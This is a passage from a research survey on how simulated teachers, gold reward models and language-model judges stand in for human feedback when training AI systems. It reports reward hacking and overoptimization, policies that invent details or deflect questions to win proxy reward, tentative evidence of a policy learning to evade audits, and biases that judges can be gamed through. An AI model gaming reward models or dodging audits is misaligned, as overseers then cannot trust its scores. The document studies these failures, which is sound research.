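That leaves the fourth cause to explain most of the gap. In Pong and Breakout the labeller cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring points, so the learned reward sometimes made it worthwhile to let the ball go past and get an easy hit on the restart. In Montezuma's Revenge the labeller penalised clips in which the character died, which the game's score does not do, and the policy became passive. The labeller also favoured clips in which the character seemed to be exploring in a promising direction. This was probably meant to help, but it created what Ibarz and colleagues call "reward pits", places where the policy kept repeating fruitless behaviour because each repetition earned a little more learned reward.

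Whether all of this counts as human error depends on what the labels are meant to capture. Someone who dislikes seeing the character die has not mislabelled anything, but grading by the game's score counts that preference as an error. No labeller wanted a character that stands around, though, so the labels also failed by the labellers' own standards. People's attempts to shape the reward improved results in Enduro in 2017 and worsened them in Pong in 2018, and neither study gives a rule for predicting which will happen.

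The random-error result also seems to conflict with B-Pref, where errors on 10% of labels often hurt performance. The difference may be due to the number of labels. The Atari runs used 6,800 and the B-Pref walking tasks used at most 2,000, and errors average out less with fewer labels. This is a guess, because the tasks and algorithms also differed.

### When the choice of teacher changes the result

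Even a flawed source can rank algorithms correctly, but two studies from 2023 give reasons to doubt the rankings that scripted teachers produce.

*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) compared three designs of reward model. A simple network scores each moment on its own. A recurrent network also considers what happened earlier in the clip. The transformer, which the paper proposes, considers the past and also learns how much weight to give each moment. The researchers trained every design on scripted labels and on human ones, then trained policies on the learned rewards. The scores below are averages over four datasets for each type of task. For the maze and locomotion tasks, 0 is a random policy and 100 is an expert. For the robot arm, the score is the percentage of successes.

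| Reward model | Maze: scripted | Maze: human | Locomotion: scripted | Locomotion: human | Arm: scripted | Arm: human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple | 26.3 | 20.2 | 79.6 | 62.4 | 77.3 | 72.8 |
| Recurrent | 39.0 | 24.3 | 85.6 | 71.0 | 73.4 | 68.7 |
| Transformer | 50.0 | 49.3 | 80.1 | 83.7 | 77.6 | 74.7 |

The two older designs scored 4 to 17 points lower when people supplied the labels instead of the scripted teacher, while the transformer's score changed by no more than 4. On the locomotion tasks, a researcher who tested only with the scripted teacher would have ranked the recurrent network first, but the transformer clearly outperformed the other two with human labels.

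That reversal is weaker than it looks because it comes from one of the four locomotion datasets. On a mixture of expert and mediocre hopping, the transformer scored 39 with scripted labels and 69 with human ones, with a standard deviation over eight runs of around 30 both times. Without that dataset, the transformer leads the recurrent network by 7 or 8 points with either teacher. The recurrent network's drop of about 15 points on the maze tasks also comes mostly from one dataset, where its score fell from 67 to 20.

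Kim and colleagues also measured how often the human and scripted teachers agreed about the same clips, and describe the disagreement as "quite high across all tasks". In one pair from the maze, the scripted teacher chose a robot that was closer to the goal but had flipped onto its back, while the human chose the one still on its feet. In another pair, the scripted teacher didn't account for a walking robot's fall. A program that totals the reward within a three-second clip can't include the reward lost after the clip ends because of a fall, but a person sees at once that a robot on its back can't keep moving.

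The human teachers in this study were the authors, following written instructions to mark down an ant robot that had fallen, even if it was nearer the goal. The disagreement was therefore partly between the benchmark's formula and the researchers' own description of the task. Because the teachers knew the benchmark well and still did not endorse its reward function as an account of good behaviour, their disagreement is stronger evidence of source error in the formula than disagreement from tired or confused amateurs would be.

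*Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling* (An, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a surprising result in the opposite direction. One method did worse with scripted labels than with human ones, even though the scripted labels were perfect by the benchmark's standard. The paper's own method trains a policy from predicted preferences, without a reward model. The paper compares it with the *Preference Transformer* reward model combined with each of two standard algorithms for training a policy from stored data, IQL and CQL. When scripted labels replaced human ones, the paper's own method and the IQL combination scored about the same as before, but the CQL combination's score dropped sharply.

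An and colleagues conclude that researchers should not treat the two kinds of labels as interchangeable, and they include the scripted results only for reference. Their method had the best average with both teachers, so the main conclusion holds with either one. The study partly depends on the earlier one, because it reuses the human labels that Kim and colleagues released for the hopping and walking robots. It leaves out the maze tasks because of "a crucial bug" in the benchmark's code, which casts some doubt on the maze columns in the table above.

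### Two tests with people from 2026

Kharyal and colleagues cite a review of the field from 2012 to 2024, which found that researchers had validated fewer than half of the proposed algorithms with human participants other than themselves.

Their own method, R4, is the best recent evidence for simulation. It learns from ratings such as "bad", "neutral" and "good" instead of comparisons. At each training step it takes one clip from each rating class, ranks the clips by predicted total reward, and adjusts the reward model to bring that ranking closer to the human one. In the user study, eight people each gave 100 ratings on one or both of two simulated tasks, hopping and reaching for a point with a robot arm.

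The participants' ratings were quite unlike the simulated ones, which are made by sorting clips into bins by true reward. Participants used anywhere from 4 to 12 rating classes, some classes contained a single clip, and clips with nearly the same true reward often received different ratings. Even so, policies trained on the human ratings did only slightly worse than policies trained on the simulated ones.

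This shows that a learning method can tolerate a good deal of variation in how people rate. R4 probably can because it uses only the order of the classes, so it makes no difference if one person's "good" is another's "excellent". But Kharyal and colleagues trained a separate reward model for each participant, so they never had to reconcile one person's labels with another's. Both tasks also have an obvious goal, and people rated a fixed set of clips, so the policy had no chance to discover behaviour that fools them. A small gap under those conditions is encouraging for simple robotics but is weak evidence about harder judgments.

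Hussonnois, Karimpanal and Rana (2026) report a smaller check in *Leveraging Human Feedback for Semantically-Relevant Skill Discovery*. Their method learns a repertoire of behaviours from labels that identify what the agent is doing or mark it as irrelevant. Nearly all of the experiments use simulated labels. For one simple task, moving around a circular room towards four target areas, the authors, who were familiar with the task, gave 400 labels in about 20 minutes. Their labels disagreed with the simulated ones 30% of the time.

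Hussonnois and colleagues attribute the disagreement to some randomness on both sides but mainly to the hand-designed reward. For example, a path might end close to a target area without entering it, and a person's label will then reasonably differ from a strict rule's. The skills learned from the two kinds of labels nevertheless looked alike, so a disagreement rate is a poor guide to how much harm the disagreement does. If people and the program differ mostly over near misses, a policy trained on either set of labels will head for the middle of the target.

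### Why random flips are a poor model of human error

Random flips like the Mistake teacher's are probably the most common way to simulate human imperfection. They leave the better clip ahead in the long run, but at rate $\epsilon$ they shrink its lead in the vote by a factor of $1 - 2\epsilon$. For a close pair, the number of labels needed to detect the lead grows by roughly

$$\frac{1}{(1-2\epsilon)^2}$$

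At a 10% error rate this is about 1.6, so 1,600 labels with that error rate are about as informative as 1,000 error-free ones. At a 30% error rate it is 6.25.

Human errors tend to depend on what the clips show. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 pairs of clips of a walking robot, 100 pairs show one robot diving forward onto its face and so covering more ground than the other, which walks steadily. Teacher A makes 100 mistakes at random, about 10 of them on the diving pairs. The other 90 or so diving labels are right, so the reward model learns that diving is bad. Teacher B judges by distance alone, gets all 100 diving pairs wrong and makes no other mistakes. Both teachers are wrong 10% of the time, but Teacher B's reward model learns that diving is good. If training continues, the policy will dive more often, so more pairs will include a dive and Teacher B's error rate will rise.

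Teacher B resembles the labeller who cared about hitting the ball in Pong. Ibarz and colleagues could distinguish that labeller's behaviour from carelessness only because they had tested random errors at the observed rate and found that the errors didn't explain the gap.

Among the B-Pref teachers, only the short-sighted one errs in a consistent direction. A more realistic script could include biases researchers have seen in people, such as a dislike of the character dying. Each such script would be a hypothesis about human labellers, which researchers would have to check against real ones.

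### How far the results carry over to people

Scripted teachers are most useful for studying proxy error. Ibarz and colleagues took reward models from successful runs, stopped updating them and used them to train new policies from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the predicted reward rose while the game's score collapsed, because the policies had found loopholes in the reward model. Since the score was known, the researchers could see exactly when the two curves diverged. They found that the problem did not persist if the teacher kept labelling new clips during training. People could in principle close loopholes in the same way, if they recognize the bad behaviour.

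Experiments with scripted teachers can underestimate how many labels a method would need from people. Going by the 2017 robotics results, a method that succeeds with 1,000 scripted labels might need up to 2,000 human ones, and the Qbert result shows that even 5,500 human labels may not be enough for some tasks. Scripted experiments can also use more labels than anyone would ask of a volunteer. B-Pref allows up to 20,000 labels for its robot-arm tasks, which would take a person 17 to 28 hours without a break for one training run, at the 2017 contractors' pace of three to five seconds per label.

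The discount may be larger for methods that select pairs that are nearly tied. On the four-legged walking task, Lee and colleagues got the best results by asking about the pairs on which the reward model was most uncertain, and many of these were near-ties.

Testing with a scripted teacher can also make an algorithm look worse than it is. In the Ant task and Enduro, people gave more useful guidance than the benchmark's reward, and the CQL combination learned more from human labels than from scripted ones. A researcher who tests such a method only with a script could wrongly discard it. This matters most where the true reward is rare or badly shaped, because a person's sense of progress adds the most there.

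The same reward function supplies the preference labels and grades the trained policy, so disagreement about what the policy should do stays hidden. If Kim and colleagues had used only the scripted teacher, a policy that left the agent on its back near the goal would have looked better than it was.

Nearly all of the evidence that people and scripts give similar results comes from tasks where people can see what matters. In 2017 the researchers removed the torque penalty because the contractors couldn't see torques. If they had kept it, the oracle would still have counted torques, and the gap between its results and the contractors' would presumably have been wider. The gap would also be wider if a robot hand only seemed to grasp an object, because this could fool someone watching a video, while a program that reads the object's position would detect the failure.

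## Reward models that stand in for people

Many researchers who train language models use a gold reward model, which has already been fitted to human choices, because they can't take a reward function from a benchmark as robotics researchers can. The gold reward model labels the training pairs and usually grades the finished policy too.

A scripted teacher applies a formula that anyone can read, while a gold reward model is a network with billions of parameters that approximates the choices of particular people. In ordinary RLHF, the same network would be the proxy. Those people may have made poor choices, and the network may predict their choices inaccurately, especially for kinds of text they never rated. Both kinds of source error are present before the experiment starts.

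### The experiment that set the pattern

Gao and colleagues used this design in 2022 to measure overoptimization. Human labels would have cost too much, because the differences are small and a curve needs many points. A reward model with 6 billion parameters therefore took the place of the people. It came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project that trained language models on human comparisons. The experiment had four steps:

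1. A policy wrote pairs of answers to a wide range of instructions.
2. The gold model scored both answers, and the higher score always won. This produced 100,000 comparisons, of which the researchers set aside 10% for validation.
3. The researchers trained proxy reward models on the comparisons, in sizes from 3 million to 3 billion parameters.
4. They optimized a policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning, and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold score.

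The proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. One formula fits the gold score under best-of-n sampling and another fits it under reinforcement learning:

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d) \qquad\qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b \log d)$$

Here $R$ is the gain in gold score over the starting policy, and $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from that policy. The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between proxies. Roughly, $a$ measures how fast the gold score rises at first, and $b$ measures how strongly further optimization lowers it.

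For best-of-n sampling, the KL divergence is $\log n - (n-1)/n$. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. Taking $a = 2$ and $b = 0.5$ as an invented example gives these gains:

| KL divergence (nats) | Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in gold score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | about 6 | 1.5 |
| 4 | about 150 | 2.0 |
| 10 | about 60,000 | 1.3 |
| 16 | about 24 million | 0 |

The gain peaks at 4 nats and is gone by 16. At that point, picking the answer the proxy scores highest out of 24 million would be no better than taking the first answer. Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000, about 6 nats, and it then predicted results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. The table's last row is therefore well outside the tested range.

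Under reinforcement learning the decline is more gradual. Whatever the coefficients, the best-of-n gain vanishes at four times the KL divergence of its peak, while the reinforcement learning gain vanishes at about 7.4 times. Reinforcement learning also uses up far more KL divergence to reach the same gold score, so equal divergence turns out to be a poor basis for comparing the two methods. (The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to the start, where its slope is infinite.)

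Gao and colleagues offer an explanation for the two coefficients. Any high proxy score is partly noise, so selecting for high scores partly selects for noise. This makes the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but, under the assumptions they analyse, would never make it fall on its own. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy will keep rewarding length past the point where it helps.

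Larger proxies had a smaller $b$, so they withstood more optimization before the gold score fell. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimization than a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but its gold score peaked at almost the same divergence. A KL penalty had about the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

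A gold reward model suits this kind of question because no group of people could score 60,000 answers to each of many prompts. Without those scores, nobody could have drawn the curve or predicted its continuation. The result is good evidence about the shape of proxy error, but it has the limits mentioned earlier (no measure of source error, and models too weak to game the proxy), and Gao and colleagues warn that their gold and proxy models may make correlated mistakes.

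### How far more labels help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, derive one from a simple selection problem. If the gold scores of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, the best of $m$ random answers beats the average by roughly $\sigma\sqrt{2 \log m}$. A dataset of $M$ comparisons contains at most $2M$ different answers, and only some fraction $p$ of them are relevant to a given prompt. The gain over the starting policy therefore can't exceed

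$$\sigma\sqrt{2 \min\{K, \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $K$ is the permitted KL divergence. Suppose $\sigma$ and $p$ are both 1 and $K$ is large. The ceiling is then 3.8 with 600 comparisons and 5.2 with 300,000, so 500 times as many labels raise it by 37%.

To test the dependence on $M$, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained each proxy on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the best gold score it could reach. For the smallest proxy, the square root of $\log M$ explained 99.2% of the variance, and plain $\log M$ explained 99.0%. The square root fitted clearly better for the larger proxies. The pattern also held when noise changed a third of the labels.

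Aouad and colleagues advise letting the permitted divergence grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. This is sensible if labels differ from the truth only by random noise, as they do in the theory and experiment. But if labellers consistently prefer confident mistakes, the advice would allow harder optimization towards those mistakes as the dataset grows. Aouad and colleagues leave a test with human preferences to future work.

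### What policies learn when the proxy overpays

The 2022 curves show how large the gap between proxy and gold scores becomes, but not what it consists of. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) uses the economic term "rent" for the unearned part of a proxy's score. Its capture index is the share of the gain in proxy score without a matching gain in gold score. If the proxy score rises by 2 standard deviations and the gold score by 1.2, the index is 0.4.

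Wang and colleagues trained small policies from two families of openly available language models, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama. They trained each policy against a proxy built on Qwen and against one built on Llama. They used the average score of two gold reward models, whose scores correlated at 0.925, as the ground truth. By the end of training, the index was between 0.41 and 0.66. The gold score levelled off instead of falling, which they attribute to their KL penalty. Gao and colleagues had set the KL penalty to zero in most of their runs.

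Some of the excess came from formatting and length. Wang and colleagues looked for more serious problems by asking the policies 300 ordinary factual questions and roughly 300 about things that don't exist, such as the provisions of the "Mazzarstead Seed Sovereignty Act of 2014".

| Policy | Proxy | Factual questions answered correctly | Factual questions left unanswered | Details invented about nonexistent things |
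| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen | before training | 41% | 10% | 83% |
| Qwen | Qwen | 35% | 10% | 97% |
| Qwen | Llama | 21% | 67% | 17% |
| Llama | before training | 35% | 21% | 95% |
| Llama | Qwen | 30% | 10% | 100% |
| Llama | Llama | 2% | 98% | 30% |

The Qwen proxy gave higher scores to confident, specific claims, and policies trained against it made things up nearly every time. They had mostly done so before training, so training mainly strengthened an existing tendency. The Llama proxy changed behavior more: policies trained against it made up much less, but they typically responded to ordinary questions by explaining how to look up the answer.

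For these questions the ground truth doesn't depend on either gold model. The researchers made up the names, so any details an answer gives about them are false, although a language model graded the answers. The Llama policy in the last row fell from 35% correct answers to 2%, yet its average gold score on the usual test prompts rose. The gold models do score wrong answers to such questions lower, but the usual prompts rarely include these questions. An average gold score can therefore hide a serious failure because of the choice of test prompts.

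Wang and colleagues also tested audits. For a random share of outputs, they replaced the proxy's score with the gold score and subtracted a fine if the proxy had overrated the output by more than a set tolerance. They kept the expected fine constant, so rarer audits carried larger fines. Two language models then compared the trained policy's answers with those from before training:

| Condition | Share of comparisons won |
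| --- | --- |
| No audits | 66.6% |
| 2% of outputs, fine multiplied by 50 | 67.2% |
| 5% of outputs, fine multiplied by 20 | 70.9% |
| 20% of outputs, fine multiplied by 5 | 71.4% |
| Gold score for every output | 75.7% |

Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones, which halved the capture index but hardly improved the answers. Wang and colleagues also tried auditing any output that their main proxy scored much higher than a proxy from the other family did. Slightly more outputs than expected fell just under the audit threshold, which is weak evidence that the policy was learning to avoid audits.

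An audit in this experiment is a query to the gold model, whose answers are correct by definition. The results are therefore evidence about how to use a limited number of reliable checks, but not about what happens if the auditor can also be fooled, as a human auditor can (a later section covers audits by people).

### When gold and proxy make the same mistakes

A numerical example helps explain the worry about correlated reward models. Suppose the true quality of answers has a variance of 1, and the proxy's score is true quality plus errors that also have a variance of 1. If the errors are normally distributed and independent of true quality, a formula from Gao and colleagues implies that answers with a proxy score of 2 have an expected true quality of 2 × 1/(1 + 1) = 1. If the gold model's errors are also unrelated to the proxy's, the gold score for these answers averages 1 too, and the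 researchers measure the shortfall correctly.

Now suppose half of the proxy's error variance comes from a quirk the gold model shares, such as giving extra points for confident phrasing. The expected gold score rises to 2 × 1.5/2 = 1.5, while the true quality is still 1. The researchers would report that 25% of the proxy score is unearned, when the real figure is 50%.

A proxy can pick up such a quirk from the gold model's labels or from pretraining the two models share. In the second case, results will look better in the experiment than in real use. A proxy trained on human labels would still inherit the quirk from pretraining, but the people grading the results might not share it.

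Wang and colleagues provide some evidence on how much family matters. Proxies scored answers from a policy of their own family 0.10 to 0.17 standard deviations higher than other proxies did, but training did not exploit same-family proxies more than others. The amount of data used to train the proxy mattered far more. When each policy picked the answer the proxy scored highest out of 64, the capture index was 0.42 for proxies trained on 5,000 pairs and 0.17 for those trained on 80,000.

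That comparison is between the policy and the proxy, but the worry here is about the proxy and the gold model. Wang and colleagues report only that each proxy correlated about equally well with the Qwen-based and Llama-based gold models, which is mildly reassuring. But both gold models belong to the same series, Skywork-Reward-V2, and were presumably trained on similar preference data, so their close agreement is weak evidence that either is right. Language models from two other companies agreed with the gold scores on 85% to 87% of the pairs they decided, but no people checked the scores.

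The problem looks more serious in Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, which is about creative writing. A generative reward model is a language model that reads two texts and writes a verdict. The gold model, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, learned from 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of 1,000 other pairs. It then labelled stories to train two types of smaller Qwen judges. Answer-only judges gave just a verdict, and thinking judges wrote out their reasoning first.

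On a fixed set of stories, the thinking judges matched the gold labels more often than the answer-only judges at every size. But policies trained with the answer-only judges received higher gold ratings in seven of eight pairings. Accuracy on the fixed set therefore poorly predicted which judge would train the better policy.

Raychev and colleagues suggest two possible explanations and say they can't distinguish between them with their data. Thinking judges may become less reliable as the policy's stories change. Alternatively, the gold model may favour whatever other answer-only Qwen models favour, because it is one itself.

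Raychev and colleagues did ask a much larger Qwen model to compare the best outputs from each type of training, on 40 prompts in each of two settings. The policies trained by answer-only judges won 42 of the 80 comparisons, which they call inconclusive. The result doesn't settle which type of judge is better, but it suggests that the gold model exaggerates the difference. The gold ratings put the answer-only outputs ahead by 135 Elo points in one setting and 269 in the other. On the standard Elo scale, those leads should produce about 60 wins out of 80, which is above the comparison's 95% interval of roughly 33 to 50. Some exaggeration is expected because the best outputs were selected using the gold model's own ratings, and the larger Qwen model used a different rubric.

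In one of the two settings, 94% of the answer-only policy's highest-rated stories began with the same line. The gold model evaluates only two stories at a time, both written for the same prompt, so it cannot detect repetition across prompts. A person who read ten of the stories would notice, but even human ratings could miss the repetition if each rater saw only one pair.

### Whether a larger simulator makes results carry over

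The main argument for trusting a gold reward model is based on its size. As an earlier section explained, Asghari and colleagues argue that results are more likely to carry over to people if the simulator is much larger than the model in training. Some of the same researchers had already made this argument in *Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (Dwaracherla, Asghari and colleagues, 2024), which gives more detail about the simulator. A learner could match a simulator of its own size almost perfectly, and any algorithm would then seem to need few labels. A much larger simulator avoids this problem, but it can be hard to imitate without being complex in the same ways as people.

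Simulated raters differ from real ones in how they disagree. When Dwaracherla and colleagues put the same question to their simulator twice, it gave the same answer about 62% of the time. They see this as similar to asking different people from a pool. But the simulator makes an independent random draw each time, while a real rater who likes short answers will keep preferring them from one comparison to the next. If one group of raters does most of the labelling, their preferences won't average out.

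The simulator's accuracy is hard to interpret for a related reason. It matched human labels about 75% of the time on two test sets. The simulator repeats its own choice 62% of the time, which implies a split of roughly 74 to 26 on a typical question. If people split the same way, even a perfect model of them would match a single person's label only about three times in four. The 75% figure is therefore consistent with a nearly perfect simulator that has little source error, but also with one that makes systematic mistakes on questions where people mostly agree.

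Size also did not guarantee a reliable gold model in the story-writing study. The gold model was at least four times as large as any policy it graded, yet a second judge did not confirm the advantage it found. In the 2024 experiments, the simulator and the learner were both Gemini models, and a small Gemini model might learn a large Gemini model's preferences more easily than a person's.

Asghari and colleagues give some grounds for optimism. Their algorithm selects the pairs of answers on which 100 small networks, attached to the reward model, disagree most. Choosing uncertain pairs can mean choosing near-ties, which people label unreliably. But in the example they print, the task is to classify a comment as positive or negative, and the algorithm selects the pair "positive" and "Neutral" over a pair that says "positive" in two different ways. People could easily judge which answer in the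 selected pair is better. In another example, the new algorithm's policy solves a maths problem that the standard pipeline's policy gets wrong, and anyone can check this without the simulator. However, these are single cases that the researchers picked as simple and extreme.

The carry-over argument would be fairly easy to test. Researchers could repeat the experiment with simulators of several sizes and see whether the new algorithm's advantage holds steady, or have people compare the final answers on a few hundred prompts. Until someone does this, the projected thousandfold saving is best read as a claim about learning from this simulator.

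### When reward models correct people

In the experiments described so far, the gold model replaces human labelers. Yeh, Tao and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable Is Human Feedback For Aligning Large Language Models?*, instead used gold models to judge labels that people had already given. They had a committee of eight leading reward models vote on every pair in Anthropic-HH, a popular public dataset of human comparisons. For about 26% of the pairs, at most three of the eight models agreed with the human label, and for 7%, none did. Yeh and colleagues take this as a sign that much of the dataset is unreliable.

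Some of the labels are plainly wrong. One prompt asked what to buy a dog for Christmas. The first answer proposed a dog bed and toys, and the second suggested talking to the dog and letting it say what it needs. The human label marked the second as better, but all eight models ranked the first higher.

Yeh and colleagues also had three new annotators judge 160 pairs and explain their choices. The more models agreed with an original label, the more often the annotators did too. Where no model agreed and the annotators also rejected the original label, the researchers attributed 64% of the cases to plain mislabelling. This supports using the committee to find labelling errors, though the sample from that group had only 40 pairs.

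Many of the pairs on which the models are divided came from the harmlessness part of the dataset, where both answers were often bad and the original raters had no way to report it. On other pairs, the annotators disagreed among themselves, for example over whether a direct answer is better than a follow-up question. In such cases, low agreement with the committee doesn't mean that the person made a mistake.

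The eight votes are also not fully independent, because seven of the models were built on two base models, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. At least five were trained on Anthropic-HH itself, which should make their scores more likely to agree with its labels. If the models' scores contradict a label anyway, the label probably goes against the pattern in the rest of the data, but it could be either a careless click or a sincere minority view.

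To clean the dataset, Yeh and colleagues reversed every label that no reward model agreed with and removed the low-agreement pairs from the harmlessness part. A policy trained on the cleaned data won or tied against one trained on the original data in 77% of 100 comparisons, but GPT-4o judged them, so this evidence for the correction comes from another model. Accuracy at predicting preferences also rose from 72% to 83%, but each figure was measured against that dataset's own test labels. Reward models had been used to change the cleaned labels, and labels that follow models' preferences are easier for a model to learn.

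Neither the human label nor the reward models should automatically overrule the other. When all eight models reject a label, the sensible response is to show the pair to a person again, as Yeh and colleagues recommend for future data collection. A second look takes little effort and will catch errors like the advice to consult the dog. Automatically reversing the label is riskier, and the risk grows as the material gets harder. If a careful rater notices a subtle error in a fluent answer and all eight models miss it, their disagreement with the rater looks the same as it would if the rater had misclicked. Reversing the label would then train the policy to prefer the answer with the error.

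## Language models as the final judge

Most of the gold reward models in the previous section return a single number, which doesn't show which qualities raise it. An LLM judge is a language model that reads written criteria and one or more outputs, then writes a verdict. Researchers can change what it rewards by editing the criteria, without collecting new labels. It can also reason in writing before it decides, for instance by listing the claims in a summary and checking each one. But text in an output can mislead the judge, which may mistake it for instructions or evidence. The distinction between reward models and LLM judges isn't sharp, since the story judges of Raychev and colleagues also wrote verdicts, although their standard came from Reddit votes.

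### Scores and comparisons

A pointwise judge scores one output at a time, and a pairwise judge picks the better of two. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) used both kinds to train policies. Its pointwise judges gave whole-number scores from 0 to 9. Whole numbers produce many ties, so the reward was the average of the possible scores, weighted by the judge's probability for each. For example, a judge that assigns 60% probability to 7 and 40% to 8 gives a reward of 7.4.

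With a pairwise judge, an answer's reward was the share of the other answers to the same prompt that it beat. Comparing every pair among eight answers takes 28 judgments, while scoring each answer separately takes eight, and pairwise training took about six times as long. The average win share within a group also can't show overall progress, because it is the same for eight terrible answers as for eight excellent ones. Benchmarks avoid this problem by comparing every system with one fixed reference.

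### Position, length, formatting and self-preference

A pairwise judge may favour an answer because it is shown first or second. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges on pairs of answers, presenting each pair in both orders. A judge without this bias would pick the first-shown answer half the time. The deviation from half ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 for Qwen 3 8B.

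Asking a judge model the same question again doesn't reveal position bias, because a judge that always picked the first answer would give the same verdict every time. Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash nearly always repeated their verdicts, yet both had a position bias of more than 12 points. The usual remedy is to present the answers in both orders and record a tie if the verdicts conflict.

Studies disagree on whether language-model judges favor longer answers. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five judges pairs of answers in which one was a padded version of the other, almost three times as long. The bias score, which is the share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter one, ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3 70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which slightly preferred the short version. Norman and colleagues found a correlation of less than 0.011 between length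 and verdict for every judge, including the same Llama model. Soumik's padded pairs are probably the more direct test of length bias, because the pairs Norman and colleagues used also differed in quality.

Formatting had a larger effect. When two answers had the same content, four of the five judges in Soumik's study strongly preferred the one with headings and bullet points, with bias scores of 0.40 to 0.76. The fifth, GPT-4o, was close to neutral at 0.10. In a sample of 30 pairs, two people chose the formatted answer 57% of the time, while those four judges chose it 73% to 97% of the time. The sample is small, but the gap suggests that readability doesn't fully explain the judges' preference.

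Self-preference is a judge's tendency to favour its own outputs over other models'. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) calls it particularly concerning because it can directly undermine an evaluation. *MM-JudgeBias* (2026) found it in judges that assess images as well as text. It isn't universal. Soumik found that judges choosing between Gemini and Claude answers did not consistently favour their own family. Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove this bias, so researchers usually choose a judge from a different family.

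A language model judge's biases somewhat distort the result of a one-off comparison, but when the judge is used in training, the policy learns to exploit them. If a judge that favors headings then grades the policy it helped train, it will count unnecessary headings as an improvement.

### How far agreement with people goes

The best argument for LLM judges is that they can agree with people about as often as people agree with each other. *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 matched the majority of three crowdworkers 65% of the time, while another crowdworker matched that majority 66% of the time. On MT-Bench, a standard set of chatbot answers, Norman and colleagues (2026) found that judges matched the human choice on 79% to 85% of the pairs where the human had a preference.

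Some of that agreement is luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the share of items on which two raters gave the same verdict, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would match by chance. With two equally common verdicts, chance agreement is 50%, so 85% agreement gives a kappa of 0.70. Norman and colleagues report kappas of only 0.38 to 0.51, a larger drop than the correction for chance can explain. Presumably the kappa figures include the pairs that people called ties, which the raw percentages leave out. If so, model judges and people often disagree about which pairs are too close to call.

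Judges with the same agreement rate can also disagree with the majority in different ways. When many raters supply the labels, their individual tastes partly cancel out. A single judge that always favors long answers could match the majority just as often, but its errors would all push the policy toward longer answers.

Judges also know more than most raters about some subjects. JudgeBench is a set of 350 comparisons in areas such as mathematics and programming, with labels based on objective correctness. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 both got about 96% right, and few crowdworkers could come close. But Llama 3.3 70B, which ranked fifth of 21 on MT-Bench, ranked twentieth on JudgeBench with 66%, so a judge that shares people's preferences may still be poor at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

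Researchers know the 96% figure only because JudgeBench includes the correct labels. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu et al., 2026) points out that human evaluators may need a model's help once tasks approach expert difficulty. At that point nobody can measure the judge's accuracy directly. One proposed response, covered later, is to have models debate in front of a person.

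### When a judge is too consistent

A judge's consistency can make an experiment misleading, even though it is usually a virtue. AlpacaFarm was an early attempt to simulate the whole process of learning from human feedback, with language models in place of crowdworkers. Dubois and colleagues first tried a single GPT-4 prompt as the annotator, and it agreed with people about as well as another person would.

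They then trained and graded policies using real crowdworkers, the single GPT-4 prompt, or a pool of 13 simulated annotators that combined several models and prompts. They reversed 25% of the pool's training labels at random. With the crowdworkers and the pool, harder optimization first raised the policies' win rate and then lowered it. With the GPT-4 prompt, the win rate never fell.

The single prompt therefore produced the wrong ranking of methods. It placed best-of-n sampling with 1,024 answers far above reinforcement learning, but when crowdworkers supplied the labels and the grades, reinforcement learning won 55% of comparisons against a reference model and best-of-1,024 won 51%.

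The likely reason is that a consistent annotator is easy to learn from. Dubois and colleagues measured how often one annotation differed from the majority of three others of the same kind. The rate was 10% for the GPT-4 prompt, 35% for people and 43% for the noisy pool. Inconsistent labels make the reward model less accurate, so it overrates more outputs, and optimization then favors those outputs. By the formula given earlier for random flips, when a quarter of the labels are reversed, 10,000 labels on close pairs are about as useful as 2,500 clean ones.

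Most of the effect seems to come from the random reversals, so the fall in win rate is proxy error. AlpacaFarm reproduces the shape of the human curve, but not the mistakes that people make consistently. The researchers could only have learned that the simulator needed more noise by comparing it with human data.

The simulation ranked methods well, with a correlation of 0.98 between simulated and human rankings across all the systems tested, or 0.94 across only those the researchers had trained themselves. But training with realistic noise produced worse policies. People preferred the policy trained with the noisy pool to the reference model 43% of the time, slightly less than before training (44%), while the policy trained with the single GPT-4 prompt reached 50%. So although a noisy simulator is better for comparing methods, a policy that people will use is better trained with a consistent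 judge.

These results come from short, simple instructions and small models that are now old. Dubois and colleagues also assumed a judge much more capable than the policy, and acknowledged that nobody building the most advanced models has one.

### A policy that learned to fool the gold standard

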